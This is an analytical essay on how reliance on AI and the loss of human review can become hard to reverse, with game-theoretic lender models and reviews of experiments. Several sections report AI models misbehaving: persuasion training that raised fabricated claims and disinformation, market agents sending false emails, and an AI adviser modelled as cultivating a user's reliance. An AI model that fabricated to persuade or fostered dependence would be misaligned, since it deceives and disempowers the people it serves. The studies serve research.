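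Path dependence means that where a system ends up depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Hysteresis is path dependence in which undoing a change takes a larger push than causing it did. To represent either, a modeller has to include something that carries the effects of past events forward, such as a technology that improves as more people adopt it, skills that fade without use, institutions that are hard to rebuild, or influence that the winners use to change the rules.

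A change can also last without any memory in the model, because the conditions that caused it last. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) calls automation irreversible, assuming that the risk-adjusted cost of AI never rises, the cost of people stays fixed and switching between them costs almost nothing. With switching costs that low, firms would rehire people as soon as AI became more expensive than people. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), everyone ends up relying on AI for tasks where training on AI output does little damage. This outcome is stable, but it does not depend on history.

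### Increasing returns

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) showed how chance can determine which of two technologies takes over a market. In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, choose a technology and keep it. Half naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

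Suppose lenders replace their loan software one at a time. Program A sends doubtful cases to a person, and program B decides every case itself. Half the lenders value A at 3 more than B, and the other half value B at 3 more than A. Each past sale adds 0.1 to a program's value, because the vendor fixes faults and more staff know how to use it. At first, every lender buys the program it prefers, so the lead moves up or down at random. Once B is 31 sales ahead, its lead is worth 3.1, and even lenders that prefer A buy B. Every later sale goes to B and widens the gap. A could win in the same way, and each program has a 50 per cent chance from an even start. The winner depends on the order in which lenders buy, so it cannot be predicted from their preferences alone.

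The path dependence in Arthur's model comes from increasing returns to adoption. Buyers all choose what is best for them at the time, so copying or a lack of calculation is not the cause. In an earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur shows that the two technologies split the market evenly if past sales reduce their value or leave it unchanged. Both can also survive if the benefits of adoption level off, as they might once a vendor has fixed most of the faults.

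Arthur notes that rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in more likely, so foresight does not necessarily help prevent it. A lender that expects B to win has a reason to buy B now, regardless of its own preference.

In this model, a remedy is much more effective if it starts early. If the regulator pays lenders 1 to choose A from the beginning, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 66 per cent. Once B leads by 100 sales, the payment must exceed 7 to win back even the lenders that naturally prefer A, and at a lead of 200 it must exceed 17.

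Arthur thinks that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and have adapted to it by the time those conditions change. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 to stop the bars of his typewriter from jamming, and typists kept the layout after the problem had gone. Lenders might likewise drop human review while their software handles only simple loans, then find it hard to restore when the software takes on difficult ones.

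According to a sceptical account on FindLaw's reference site, economists use "lock-in" more narrowly, to mean an inferior outcome where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching would not cost much. By that standard, lenders that face a huge bill for rebuilding their review departments are not locked in. The definition suits a dispute about whether markets are efficient, but it suits the loss of human control less well, because much of what people fear is that control would be very hard to get back.

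### A market that does not return

Let *x* be the share of lenders that have dropped heavy review, and let the gain from dropping it be *a* + 0.5*x*. The term *a* covers everything that does not depend on other lenders, such as wages and fees. The coefficient 0.5 measures how much the gain rises as other lenders drop review.

If nearly every lender still reviews heavily, *x* is close to 0 and the gain is about *a*, so light review spreads once *a* rises above 0. If nearly every lender has dropped heavy review, the gain is about *a* + 0.5, so heavy review returns only if *a* falls below −0.5.

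| *a* | Equilibria in the payoff table | Market that starts at 1% light review | Market that starts at 99% light review | Either market, with the 0.5 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | Heavy review | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| −0.2 | Heavy review, or light review | Heavy | Light | Heavy |
| 0.1 | Light review | Light | Light | Light |

When *a* is −0.2, a payoff table has both outcomes as equilibria, along with an unstable mixture in which 40 per cent of lenders review lightly. The table doesn't show which outcome the market is in, because that depends on past values of *a*. Setting the 0.5 to zero removes this dependence, so light review spreads when *a* is above 0 and retreats when it is below.

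The replicator equation also shows how quickly lenders drop heavy review. Suppose *a* rises to 0.1, each 0.1 of gain makes light review grow 10 per cent a year faster than heavy review, and 1 per cent of lenders start with light review. Their share takes about 20 years to reach 10 per cent, 10 more to reach 50 per cent and only 5 more to reach 90 per cent. If a regulator lowers *a* to −0.2 in year 28, when fewer than 40 per cent of lenders have dropped heavy review, the market returns to heavy review. The same measure fails in year 30, when nearly half of lenders have dropped it.

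### Lost skills

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) derives a gain of this form from assumptions about skill. In the model, people work either unaided or with AI, and they imitate those who earn more. Unaided work pays in proportion to a person's skill, which grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. AI-assisted work pays a fixed amount minus a crowding cost, which grows as more people use AI because work done with the same tools looks alike and loses value.

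Once skills have settled, the gain from using AI is *a* plus *x* times the difference between the value of lost skill and the crowding cost. If full reliance on AI destroys skill worth 0.75 and the crowding cost is 0.25, the difference is 0.5. If the crowding cost were above 0.75, the difference would be negative, and the population would settle at a mixture of the two ways of working. Skill loss therefore makes adoption hard to reverse only if it outweighs crowding. Frigerio and colleagues find that AI tools with more varied output would, for the same reason, make widespread reliance harder to undo.

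That calculation exaggerates the hysteresis because it treats everyone as having the average skill. People who still work unaided are better at it than average, and others compare AI with what these people earn. If people keep to one way of working for about as long as skills take to adjust, the 0.75 falls by half and the 0.5 falls to 0.125. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' examples, the gap between the AI benefit at which people adopt AI and the benefit at which they return to unaided work narrows from 0.6 to about 0.17.

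*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies a similar population without crowding and finds that skill loss affects when the population returns to unaided work, but not when it adopts AI. A population of experts, whose unaided work is worth 1, adopts AI when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Without skill loss, it would return to unaided work as soon as the value of AI-assisted work fell below 1, but with skill loss it returns only when that value falls below 0.32.

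How fast people forget affects neither threshold. The return to working without AI depends on how fast they relearn, because a person who stops using AI starts with almost no skill and has to become good enough for others to imitate before giving up. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does matter between the two thresholds, where both outcomes are possible. When AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, making people forget four times as fast lowers the tipping point from 71 to 48 per cent of the population using AI. A lender that keeps good training materials for new reviewers may therefore do more for an eventual return than one that slows the loss of skill among its current staff.

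Lambiotte also shows that populations with the same averages can end up in different states. In simulations where 70 per cent of people use AI and mean skill is 0.6, some populations return to unaided work and others end up with everyone using AI. Populations return to unaided work if a large fraction of the remaining non-users are skilled. A given amount of skill counts about three times as much in a non-user as in an AI user, whose skill keeps fading. A survey of how many lenders use AI and how competent their staff are on average would not show how skill is divided between users and non-users.

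A temporary advantage for AI can have lasting effects on adoption. When Lambiotte doubles the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returns it to 0.6, adoption remains high afterward if the increase lasted longer than about 16 rounds of decisions. For people who reconsider their tools once a week, that would be about four months of low prices.

All these figures depend on assumed rates. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which also finds a threshold beyond which reliance on AI reinforces itself, calls for randomised trials that vary people's access to AI and track their skills. Such trials could measure forgetting and relearning, but they would have to last long enough for people to lose skills.

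### Institutions and rules

Some losses are hard to reverse because a firm has stopped doing something that is expensive to restart. A lender may close its appeals office, or stop keeping records that a person can read. Suppose reopening the office has a one-time cost of 2, and heavy review would then earn 0.1 more a year than light review. The lender would need 20 years to recover the cost, even ignoring interest, so it may leave the office closed. Under the same conditions, a lender that never closed its office would keep it open. This dependence on past choices, called hysteresis, can occur even without competitors.

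Rules can last in the same way. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to suggest that early decisions about AI regulation may have lasting effects on who benefits from AI.

Kulveit and colleagues emphasise influence over the rules, which makes the loss harder to reverse because it changes *a* itself. Suppose every lender has dropped heavy review and *a* is −0.2. A regulator has to lower *a* by more than 0.3 to bring heavy review back. If the lenders' lobbying relaxes the rules enough to raise *a* by 0.02 a year, then after ten years *a* is 0, the regulator has to lower it by more than 0.5, and the people who want heavy review back have less influence than they did at the start.

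### When foresight stops the slide

A forward-looking game can include the same lost capacity. Let *k* be the fraction of its review capacity that a lender has lost. This fraction rises towards 1 while the lender reviews lightly and falls towards 0 while it reviews heavily, closing the remaining gap at a rate of 20 per cent a year in both cases. Light review has a payoff of *a* and heavy review has a payoff of −0.5*k*, so the gain from switching from heavy to light review is *a* + 0.5*k*.

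Suppose cheap software raises *a* to 0.1 for five years, after which it falls back to −0.2. A lender that drops heavy review for those five years gains 0.1 a year but loses 63 per cent of its capacity by the end. Returning to heavy review then costs it 0.32 a year at first, and less as its staff relearn. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the gain is worth 0.44 and the recovery costs 0.98. A lender that looks ahead would therefore keep its reviewers unless it discounts the future at more than about 18 per cent a year.

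This works because the lender bears its own loss. Suppose instead that *k* measures the supply of trained reviewers across an industry of a hundred lenders. A single lender that drops heavy review still gains 0.44 and adds only about 0.01 to its own later costs. All hundred drop it, even with perfect foresight, and all end up worse off. When the software stops being cheap, a lender still earns 0.12 more from light review than from heavy review, so none returns to heavy review alone and the supply of reviewers keeps shrinking. Returning together would cost each lender 1.26, while staying with light review would cost it 4.

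A model of shared knowledge by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar has a similar structure. In the model, as the critique *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) describes it, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. AI can replace the private benefit without replacing the public one, and shared knowledge then declines. The critique also points out that the outcome depends on how much people cut their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured.

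When lenders share the loss, foresight could still stop the decline if they could see one another's staffing and each kept its reviewers only as long as the others did. Fudenberg and Koh's firms sustain restraint in much the same way. The threat to dismiss reviewers is less believable with a hundred lenders than with two, because ninety-nine would have to carry it out in response to one. If the loss falls only on borrowers, lenders have no loss of their own to foresee.

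Lenders that only copy others might avoid this trap. If 1 per cent of them reviewed lightly at the start, five years of cheap software would raise that share to less than 2 per cent, after which it would shrink again. Slow imitation protects a market only when the incentive to review lightly is brief.

AI vendors may also look ahead. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one AI adviser and one person, whose reliance on the advice grows or fades depending on the adviser's messages. The adviser earns approval in each round, and can give up some approval now to build reliance that brings it more later. In Oberman's example, the adviser does best to answer plainly if the relationship lasts 15 rounds, but to cultivate reliance if it lasts 16. Limiting the adviser's influence caps what the person can lose from then on, and resetting its memory often enough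 removes the reason to cultivate reliance, but neither restores what the person has already lost. Oberman does not model competing firms, but the result suggests that a patient vendor could speed up a gradual loss that patient customers would avoid.

### What each model predicts

The table applies the three kinds of model to lenders who gain more from dropping heavy review as more of the others drop it. A dagger marks a prediction that conflicts with another in the same row.

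| | Static game | Forward-looking game | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No prediction, because the payoffs contain no dates. | Sudden, because lenders that expect the rest to drop review gain by moving at once. † | Slow, then fast, because a rare practice offers few examples to copy. † |
| Warning signs | *a* close to 0, because the best reply changes there. | Lenders stop training reviewers while review is still common, because they act on forecasts. † | Light-review lenders outgrow the others first, because copying follows success. † |
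| Reversibility | Undetermined when *a* is between −0.5 and 0, because both outcomes are equilibria. | Possible in that range if lenders return together, because shared capacity then recovers. † | Only below −0.5, and only if some heavy-review lenders survive for others to copy. † |
| New entrants | No effect, because they face the same payoffs. † | Bad for restraint, because they have promised nothing and can undercut those that have. † | Good or bad, because they may bring whichever practice the market lacks. † |
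| Better-informed or better-motivated leaders | Information helps if leaders had misjudged the payoffs. Good motives help if they outweigh the gain from dropping review. | Large effect if each lender bears its own loss of capacity, because its leaders will avoid that loss. † | Small effect, because a lender that keeps review at a loss shrinks. † |
| Remedy that works | Changing payoffs, because light review stops being an equilibrium once *a* is below −0.5. | Making commitments verifiable, because lenders hold back if they can see that others do. † | Changing what lenders copy or retain, because a practice spreads only from those that still have it. † |

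The conflict over remedies also affects how long a fee has to last. Suppose 99 per cent of lenders review lightly, *a* is −0.2, and a fee of 0.4 lowers it to −0.6. Lenders that calculate all restore heavy review at once, because heavy review now pays better even with no capacity left. After 4.6 years, they have recovered enough capacity for the fee to end. Lenders that copy have very few heavy reviewers to copy, so their light-review share takes at least 31 years to fall below 40 per cent. If the fee ends before then, light review spreads again.

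The recovery would shorten to about 11 years if the regulator had kept a tenth of the market on heavy review, for instance by making it a condition of some licences. Harré compares firms' routines to genes, except that routines also pass from firm to firm. A regulator can therefore also influence which routines spread between lenders, by publishing the results of those that review heavily or by training the consultants who advise the rest. Lenders that only copy others would ignore verifiable commitments.

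The warning signs from selection models are easier to observe than the others, but some are easy to misread. A small group of light-review lenders loses half its share in about 3.5 years when *a* is −0.2, but in about 35 years when *a* is −0.02. If experiments with light review keep failing but take longer and longer to fail, that is a sign that the market is close to tipping. Sahoo proposes watching how often people challenge automated recommendations and how long experts stay in their posts. Fewer challenges could mean that people have lost the ability to object, or that the software has improved. Giving reviewers a sample of decisions with known errors would help to tell these apart.

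An entrant with trained reviewers could start a recovery, while one that has never employed any could start the decline. Lambiotte's model represents newcomers, along with curiosity and other things, as random experiments. If 2 per cent of decisions are experiments, the range in which both outcomes are stable shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. Adoption then starts sooner but is also easier to reverse.

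Leaders matter most where a lender can keep its reviewers without shrinking, and least where lenders compete for survival. A cooperative bank whose members accept lower returns might keep heavy review for decades, whatever its rivals do. It would then matter more to the market than its size suggests, because it would be one of the few places from which heavy review could spread again. A regulator who doesn't know whether lenders calculate or copy could start by protecting a few such banks while heavy review is still common. This would cost little at that stage, and it would shorten the recovery by twenty years if lenders turned out to copy.

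## Testing the predictions in controlled experiments

An experimenter can set the payoffs of a race and record every move to see how competitors respond to danger and to each other. This is seldom possible in real markets, because nobody knows the payoffs exactly and firms keep many of their choices private.

### People in a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned Han and colleagues' 2020 model into a game for pairs of people recruited online. Each player ran a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The two players chose at the same time, then saw each other's move, earnings and position. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then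 on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Two Safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the two players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore always earned more in the round itself, but it raised the risk of a setback at the end, when only the winner could lose everything. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

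Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. In the main analysis of 338 participants in 172 pairs, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk.

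After seeing these results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the 60 per cent group is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the new group played later and, unlike the 60 per cent group, was mostly South African, and the difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

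The payoffs predict a much larger response to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han work out the equilibria among four strategies. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that rival has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

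The table compares people's choices with the equilibria and with a selection model in which players copy whoever earns more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reconstructed that model for a later experiment, and the selection figures come from their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Play in equilibrium | Unsafe choices under strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
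| 10% | 64% | Always Unsafe | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | Always Unsafe | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | Always Safe | 2% |

Both models predict a switch from almost entirely Unsafe to almost entirely Safe play between 60 and 90 per cent, but people's behaviour did not change over that range. At 90 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe. If firms behaved the same way, raising an already large penalty would do little to make them careful.

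### What the fitted selection model adds

Fernández Domingos and Han's selection model resembled people's behaviour only when selection was so weak that it had little effect. With strong selection, a player almost always copies anyone who earned a few units more, so one strategy takes over. In the version that fits best, a player copies someone who earned 50 units more with a probability of only 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Players also switch strategy at random one time in twenty.

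This noise explains most of the fit. Without selection, the four strategies would be equally common and exactly half of all choices would be Unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. People chose Unsafe 56 to 64 per cent of the time, not far above half. The model also has two adjustable numbers and only three treatments to match, so its fit is weak evidence that better strategies were displacing worse ones.

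More successful strategies could not have displaced less successful ones during the experiment. Each person played one race against one opponent and never learned how other pairs had done, so nobody could copy a more successful player. An experiment on selection would have people play several races and show them other players' strategies and earnings between races.

### Reacting to a rival

Neither hypothesis was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one regression, a person with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe had about a 70 per cent chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this association is only marginally significant once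 the regression includes the opponent's last move.

The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. It holds after rounds in which both players chose Safe, where being one step behind would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again than those who were behind. One possible reason is that Unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many who prefer Unsafe anyway.

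These patterns need confirmation in a new experiment. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the opponent's last move and the race position are only marginally significant. The opponent's last move also depends on what the participant did earlier, so its association with the participant's next move cannot be attributed solely to a reaction to the opponent. And because every participant had a rival, the experiment does not measure how much competition contributed to unsafe play.

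If the reaction is real, it is a problem for any model in which each actor chooses only once, because two pairs with identical payoffs could settle at different levels of safety if one of them happened to start badly. The reaction would also fit the prediction that forward-looking lenders hold back if they can see that others do. But players could produce the same reaction by copying their opponent's last move, which takes no foresight. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by changing the chance that the race ends after each round, since only players who look ahead should respond to that change.

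The experiment is better evidence of the direction in which firms and states would respond than of how strongly they would respond. A manager who sees a competitor cut its safety testing may well do the same. But managers can also talk to competitors, sign agreements and consult colleagues, and they have far more than £2 at stake. An accident with a state's AI could harm its rivals and its own citizens, whereas a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it.

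### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues put seven language models through the same race in August 2026, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Five were versions that OpenAI and Google sell as fast and cheap, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

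The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 12 to 15 per cent of decisions at all three risk levels, while Gemini 3 Flash's Unsafe rate fell from 100 per cent at the lowest risk to 54 per cent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every low-risk decision and almost never at high risk. This pattern resembles the sharp switch in the equilibrium analysis, but the model's average Unsafe rate of 33 per cent suggests that it had already switched to Safe at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, where the equilibrium is still Unsafe.

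People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues grouped 760 records of play by people and models according to how similar the moves were. They found eleven groups, and people appeared in all of them. Claude Opus 5's play fell entirely into two groups, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano matched people's average closely, but its moves depended much less on what its opponent had just done.

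Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from cautious to bold. Going from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured risk preferences had almost no relationship with how they played. These results are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured an attitude that people already had but gave the models an instruction.

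It is unclear how well the seven models understood the race, because the comprehension test covered a smaller and older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. Newer models may do much better. Still, researchers should check that a model can follow the game before concluding that it chose Safe out of caution.

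### Races with more players

In the equilibrium model, each extra competitor makes restraint harder to sustain. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano:

| Players | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. This tests the prediction only weakly, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

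These races illustrate how hard it is to measure the effect of falling behind. With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When told to be bold, it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that being ahead did not cause the higher rate, because players who had already chosen Unsafe often were more likely to be in the lead, and they kept choosing it. To test this, an experimenter would have to assign positions at random.

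### If models advise or decide

Suppose a hundred lenders are deciding how much human review to keep. Lenders whose managers made this decision themselves would probably try a range of policies, but if all the lenders consulted the same AI model with similar instructions, many might get the same answer, leaving little variation for selection to act on. The important competition would then be between models. If the lenders switched to a model that recommended less review, the whole market could reduce review within weeks, even if no manager had become more willing to take risks.

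The payoffs of the race suggest that lenders that compared average earnings might keep a model that always chose Unsafe over one that always chose Safe. If the two played each other at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the unsafe model would earn about 12 units on average and the safe model about 5. Two developers that imitate each other similarly end up unsafe. The experiment does not show which of the seven models would win customers from the others, because each played only against copies of itself.

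Testing a model against a copy of itself is the right comparison if two rivals use the same AI adviser, as two governments might. But the instructions each government gives could matter more than the model. A ministry that told its AI to act boldly might get very different advice from one that told it to be careful. An agreement between governments about which models to use would therefore achieve little if each could write its own instructions in secret.

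### Selection by audience approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to Alexander's essay, tested what happens when developers train models to win customers, voters or followers. They used two open models, Qwen and Llama, with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 people, all played by another language model, voted for the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model only on the winning messages.

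This is selection by audience approval. The messages vary, the audience chooses among them, and training passes the features of the chosen messages on to the next version of the model. If a false claim wins votes, or happens to appear alongside something else that does, the next version will make more claims like it.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. They used another language model to check the messages for misconduct.

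| Task and model | Contests won after training | Share of messages with misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.0%, populism 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%, populism 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.0%, harmful encouragement 1.6% → 1.7% |
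| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | Disinformation 7.8% → 6.6%, harmful encouragement 1.0% → 1.2% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons, usually from a low level. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, had broadly similar effects. It produced the largest increase reported in the abstract, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The win rate in that case was 57.5 per cent. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs one trained model's gain in success with another's misconduct, so the table is a better guide to each model's results.

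The table also shows that misconduct and success did not always rise together. Training for approval sometimes increased misconduct even when the misconduct did not cause the success. In sales, Llama gained the most with hardly any more misrepresentation, while Qwen misrepresented products more often and gained almost nothing. On social media, Llama became both more popular and more accurate.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated audience members by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of giving them biographies, the models' success rose again, as did misrepresentation and populism. On average, disinformation in elections did not change, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. This shows that training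 for simulated customers can produce descriptions that appeal to real ones. But the people comparing the descriptions never bought the products, so they had no chance to discover a false claim and stop trusting the seller.

The experiment most closely resembles a company testing its adverts on customers and training its AI on the most successful ones. It is less like a race to the bottom between two companies, because during training each model's messages competed only with other messages from the same model, and no rival adapted to them. It is relevant to how candidates compete for votes within a state, but not to how governments compete with one another.

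A company that supplies AI models can limit this kind of selection. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service, OpenAI rejected the election task on safety grounds. They met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media, so a seller or influencer could still reward a model for whatever the audience liked.

### Stronger training for persuasion

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with a different task and training method. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, and tried to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could identify unsupported claims. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's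 guilt changed.

Training one of the models raised the average shift in an initially sceptical juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two tasks the models had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

This supports El and Zou's general claim but doesn't replicate their experiment. Only one model did the persuading in each case, so the increase in fabrication required a reward for persuasion but not a competitor. A monopoly that trained its AI to increase sales could get the same result. Competition matters if it makes companies train harder for persuasion, or prevents them from stopping when they notice the harm.

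Logical arguments, as well as fabrication and pressure, were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Wei and colleagues conclude that when only persuasion is rewarded, training can favour whichever successful tactics are easiest to find. They also found that models became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training continued. Selection can therefore make false claims more common without making a model more intent on deceiving.

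The most effective remedies tested combined a penalty for misconduct with guidance on acceptable tactics and a few honest examples. Training models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest by itself. These results fit the selection model's prediction that a remedy has to change what succeeds or gets copied. But a company still needs a reason to include the penalty if its competitors gain customers by leaving it out.

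### Does misconduct pay?

Models can mislead one another even when nobody is selecting them for success. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents with different owners competed and exchanged 2,583 emails. A classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false claims that the agents could have checked. Agents were more likely to send such emails when they were short of stock or had just received one, which resembles people's tendency to answer an Unsafe move with another. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send them. Finding dishonest agents in a competitive market therefore does not show that selection made them dishonest.

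Selection might make AI agents more honest. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose content for a simulated market. When the instructions presented economic success as a matter of survival, the share of harmful choices rose by 14.8 percentage points on average. But agents that behaved ethically earned more, both alone and in tournaments. The others chose harmful content because they overestimated what it would earn, and they did so at the start rather than learning to from results.

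Here the agents believed harmful choices would earn more, but the ethical agents had higher earnings. A model in which agents act on their beliefs would predict more harm under pressure, which is what happened. A model in which owners keep the highest-earning agents would predict less harm over time, as long as the ethical agents keep their advantage. An experimenter could test the second prediction by copying the top earners after each round, dropping the lowest, and counting harmful choices in each generation. Repeating the test in a market where harmful content earned more would show whether the same selection made the agents more harmful.

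## Testing the predictions against markets, states and the AI industry

Selection in a market depends on which companies grow, close or attract imitators, because no experimenter copies the top earners and drops the rest. Economists have measured growth and closure for tens of thousands of companies. Their results help a modeller judge whether companies that hand authority to AI would crowd out the others, and how soon.

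### How strongly markets select firms

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues tested the replicator equation on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, using records from between 2000 and 2007. They treated a firm's productivity (value added per worker) as its fitness, so the equation predicts that firms more productive than their industry's average will gain market share.

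An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve, or because workers move from less productive firms to more productive ones. The second effect reflects selection. To separate the two, Dosi and colleagues measured improvement by multiplying each firm's change in productivity by its average share of employment, and selection by multiplying each firm's change in employment share by its average productivity.

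A regulator can use the same method to find out why human review is declining. Suppose two lenders have equal market shares, and the first sends 80 per cent of its decisions to a person while the second sends 20 per cent. The market average is 50 per cent. A year later, the first lender sends 70 per cent and its market share has fallen to 45 per cent, while the second still sends 20 per cent. The average is now 42.5 per cent. The first lender's cut in review accounts for 4.75 points of the 7.5-point fall, and the movement of customers to the second lender accounts for the other 2.75.

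In the four countries, movement between firms contributed very little. The figures are medians across industries:

| | France | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of productivity growth that came from employment moving between firms | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |
| Share of the variation in firms' sales growth that productivity accounts for | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |

The negative figure for Germany means that employment moved slightly towards less productive firms. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, despite their reputation for freer markets, and no industry had strong selection in all four countries. In textiles, movement between firms accounted for 57 per cent of productivity growth in France but reduced it in the other three countries.

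The lower row of the table comes from a more direct test of whether productivity predicts growth in sales. Nearly all of productivity's predictive power came from changes in it. A firm that became 10 per cent more productive typically sold about 2 per cent more that year. If it kept its advantage afterwards, it did not continue to outgrow its rivals, although the replicator equation predicts that it would. The productivity gaps between firms were large enough to matter. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it.

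Even the modest link between firms' growth and changes in their productivity may overstate selection. When orders rise and a firm meets them with the same staff, its sales and its value added per worker both rise, although no customer has chosen it for its efficiency. Dosi and colleagues looked for effects of past growth on productivity and concluded that any bias would make selection look stronger than it is, but this check cannot detect sales and productivity rising together within one year.

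Prices can have the opposite effect and hide selection. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe producers' quantities and prices separately, and found that more efficient producers charged less. For example, two producers might have the same staff and costs, but one makes and sells 1,000 units at $8 each while the other makes and sells 800 at $10 each. Both take in $8,000, so they look equally productive when measured by revenue, although the first makes 25 per cent more. Foster and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which relied on revenue, understated the effect of efficiency on survival.

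Similarly, a lender that drops human review and passes the saving on as lower interest rates might win customers without looking more productive in its accounts. To measure selection on review practice, researchers should directly compare the growth of heavy-review and light-review lenders.

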